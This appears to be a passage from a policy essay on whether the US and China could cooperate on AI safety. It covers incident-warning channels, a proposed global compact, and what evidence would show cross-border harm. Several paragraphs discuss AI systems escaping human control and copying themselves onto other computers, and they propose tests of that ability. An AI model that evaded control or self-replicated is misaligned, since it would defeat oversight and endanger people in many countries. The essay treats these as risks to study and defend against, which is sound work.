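*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see the most room for cooperation between the two countries on shared vulnerabilities, such as cybersecurity, and on managing crises through agreed channels. The cryptography case shows how difficult cooperation on cybersecurity would be. Warning a rival about a secret weakness helps it protect itself, but also helps it attack anyone who has not yet switched to different encryption. Neither government has said publicly whether finding such a weakness would count as an incident it must report.

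Warnings about an escaped AI system or a new virus are easier to share, because they can help the other country defend itself without making its AI more capable. But they also reveal a failure and perhaps how far a project has advanced. A government is more likely to send one if it expects to need the other country's help.

Greminger is more optimistic, and thinks a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient" to get even rivals to negotiate. He supports a global compact proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, under which states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and joint responses. He cites the ozone layer as a precedent. But the ozone agreement also relied on cheap substitutes, payments to poor countries and a ban on trade with outsiders, and AI has no obvious substitute that would give a state the same power with less danger.

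Sullivan points out that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons for other reasons besides the difficulty of inspection. The same model may help scientists cure diseases and help soldiers kill. In the United States, competing private companies build the technology, so the government cannot simply promise restraint on their behalf. These obstacles would remain even if every government knew that a catastrophe would harm its own country.

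### Evidence about who would suffer

A test showing that an AI system tries to avoid human control is evidence about how likely a disaster is, but not about whether a disaster that began in California would reach Beijing. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of an accident at an American project at 10 percent, and the chance that it would spread to China at 30 percent. By their estimate, China then has a 3 percent chance of being harmed. Evidence that the chance of an accident is 20 percent would double that to 6 percent. Evidence that any accident would spread to China would instead raise it to 10 percent, even though an accident would be no more likely.

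Researchers could learn more about how AI systems might spread by testing whether they can copy themselves to other computers, and what hardware the copies need. If the copies need rare chips, the damage might be concentrated in the countries with the largest data centres. It would still fall on the United States and China, whose choices matter most. If the copies can run on ordinary computers, almost every country could be at risk.

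Governments could also find out how far their banks, power grids and hospitals depend on the same software and cryptography as those in other countries. If two countries use the same program, a weakness in it is a better reason to expect harm to both than the general claim that AI crosses borders. Records of past incidents would help if they showed where the harm began, who else it affected and how quickly it spread.

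Whether a state could protect itself is a separate question, which realistic exercises could help answer. A country might plan to disconnect its networks from the rest of the world if an AI system escaped human control in another country. If disconnecting would cause losses of 50 and the system would cause losses of 200, the country could limit its losses to 50 by acting in time. If it found out too late, it would lose the full 200. For a pandemic, an equivalent exercise would test how long the country needs to make and distribute a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus.

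Such evidence would persuade only governments that trusted its source. In the 1980s Weinberger dismissed Soviet research on nuclear winter as propaganda, and Chinese officials may suspect that American warnings about AI are meant to slow China down. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could help. If American and Chinese laboratories each tested the same openly available models for the ability to spread, each government could rely on its own scientists' results.
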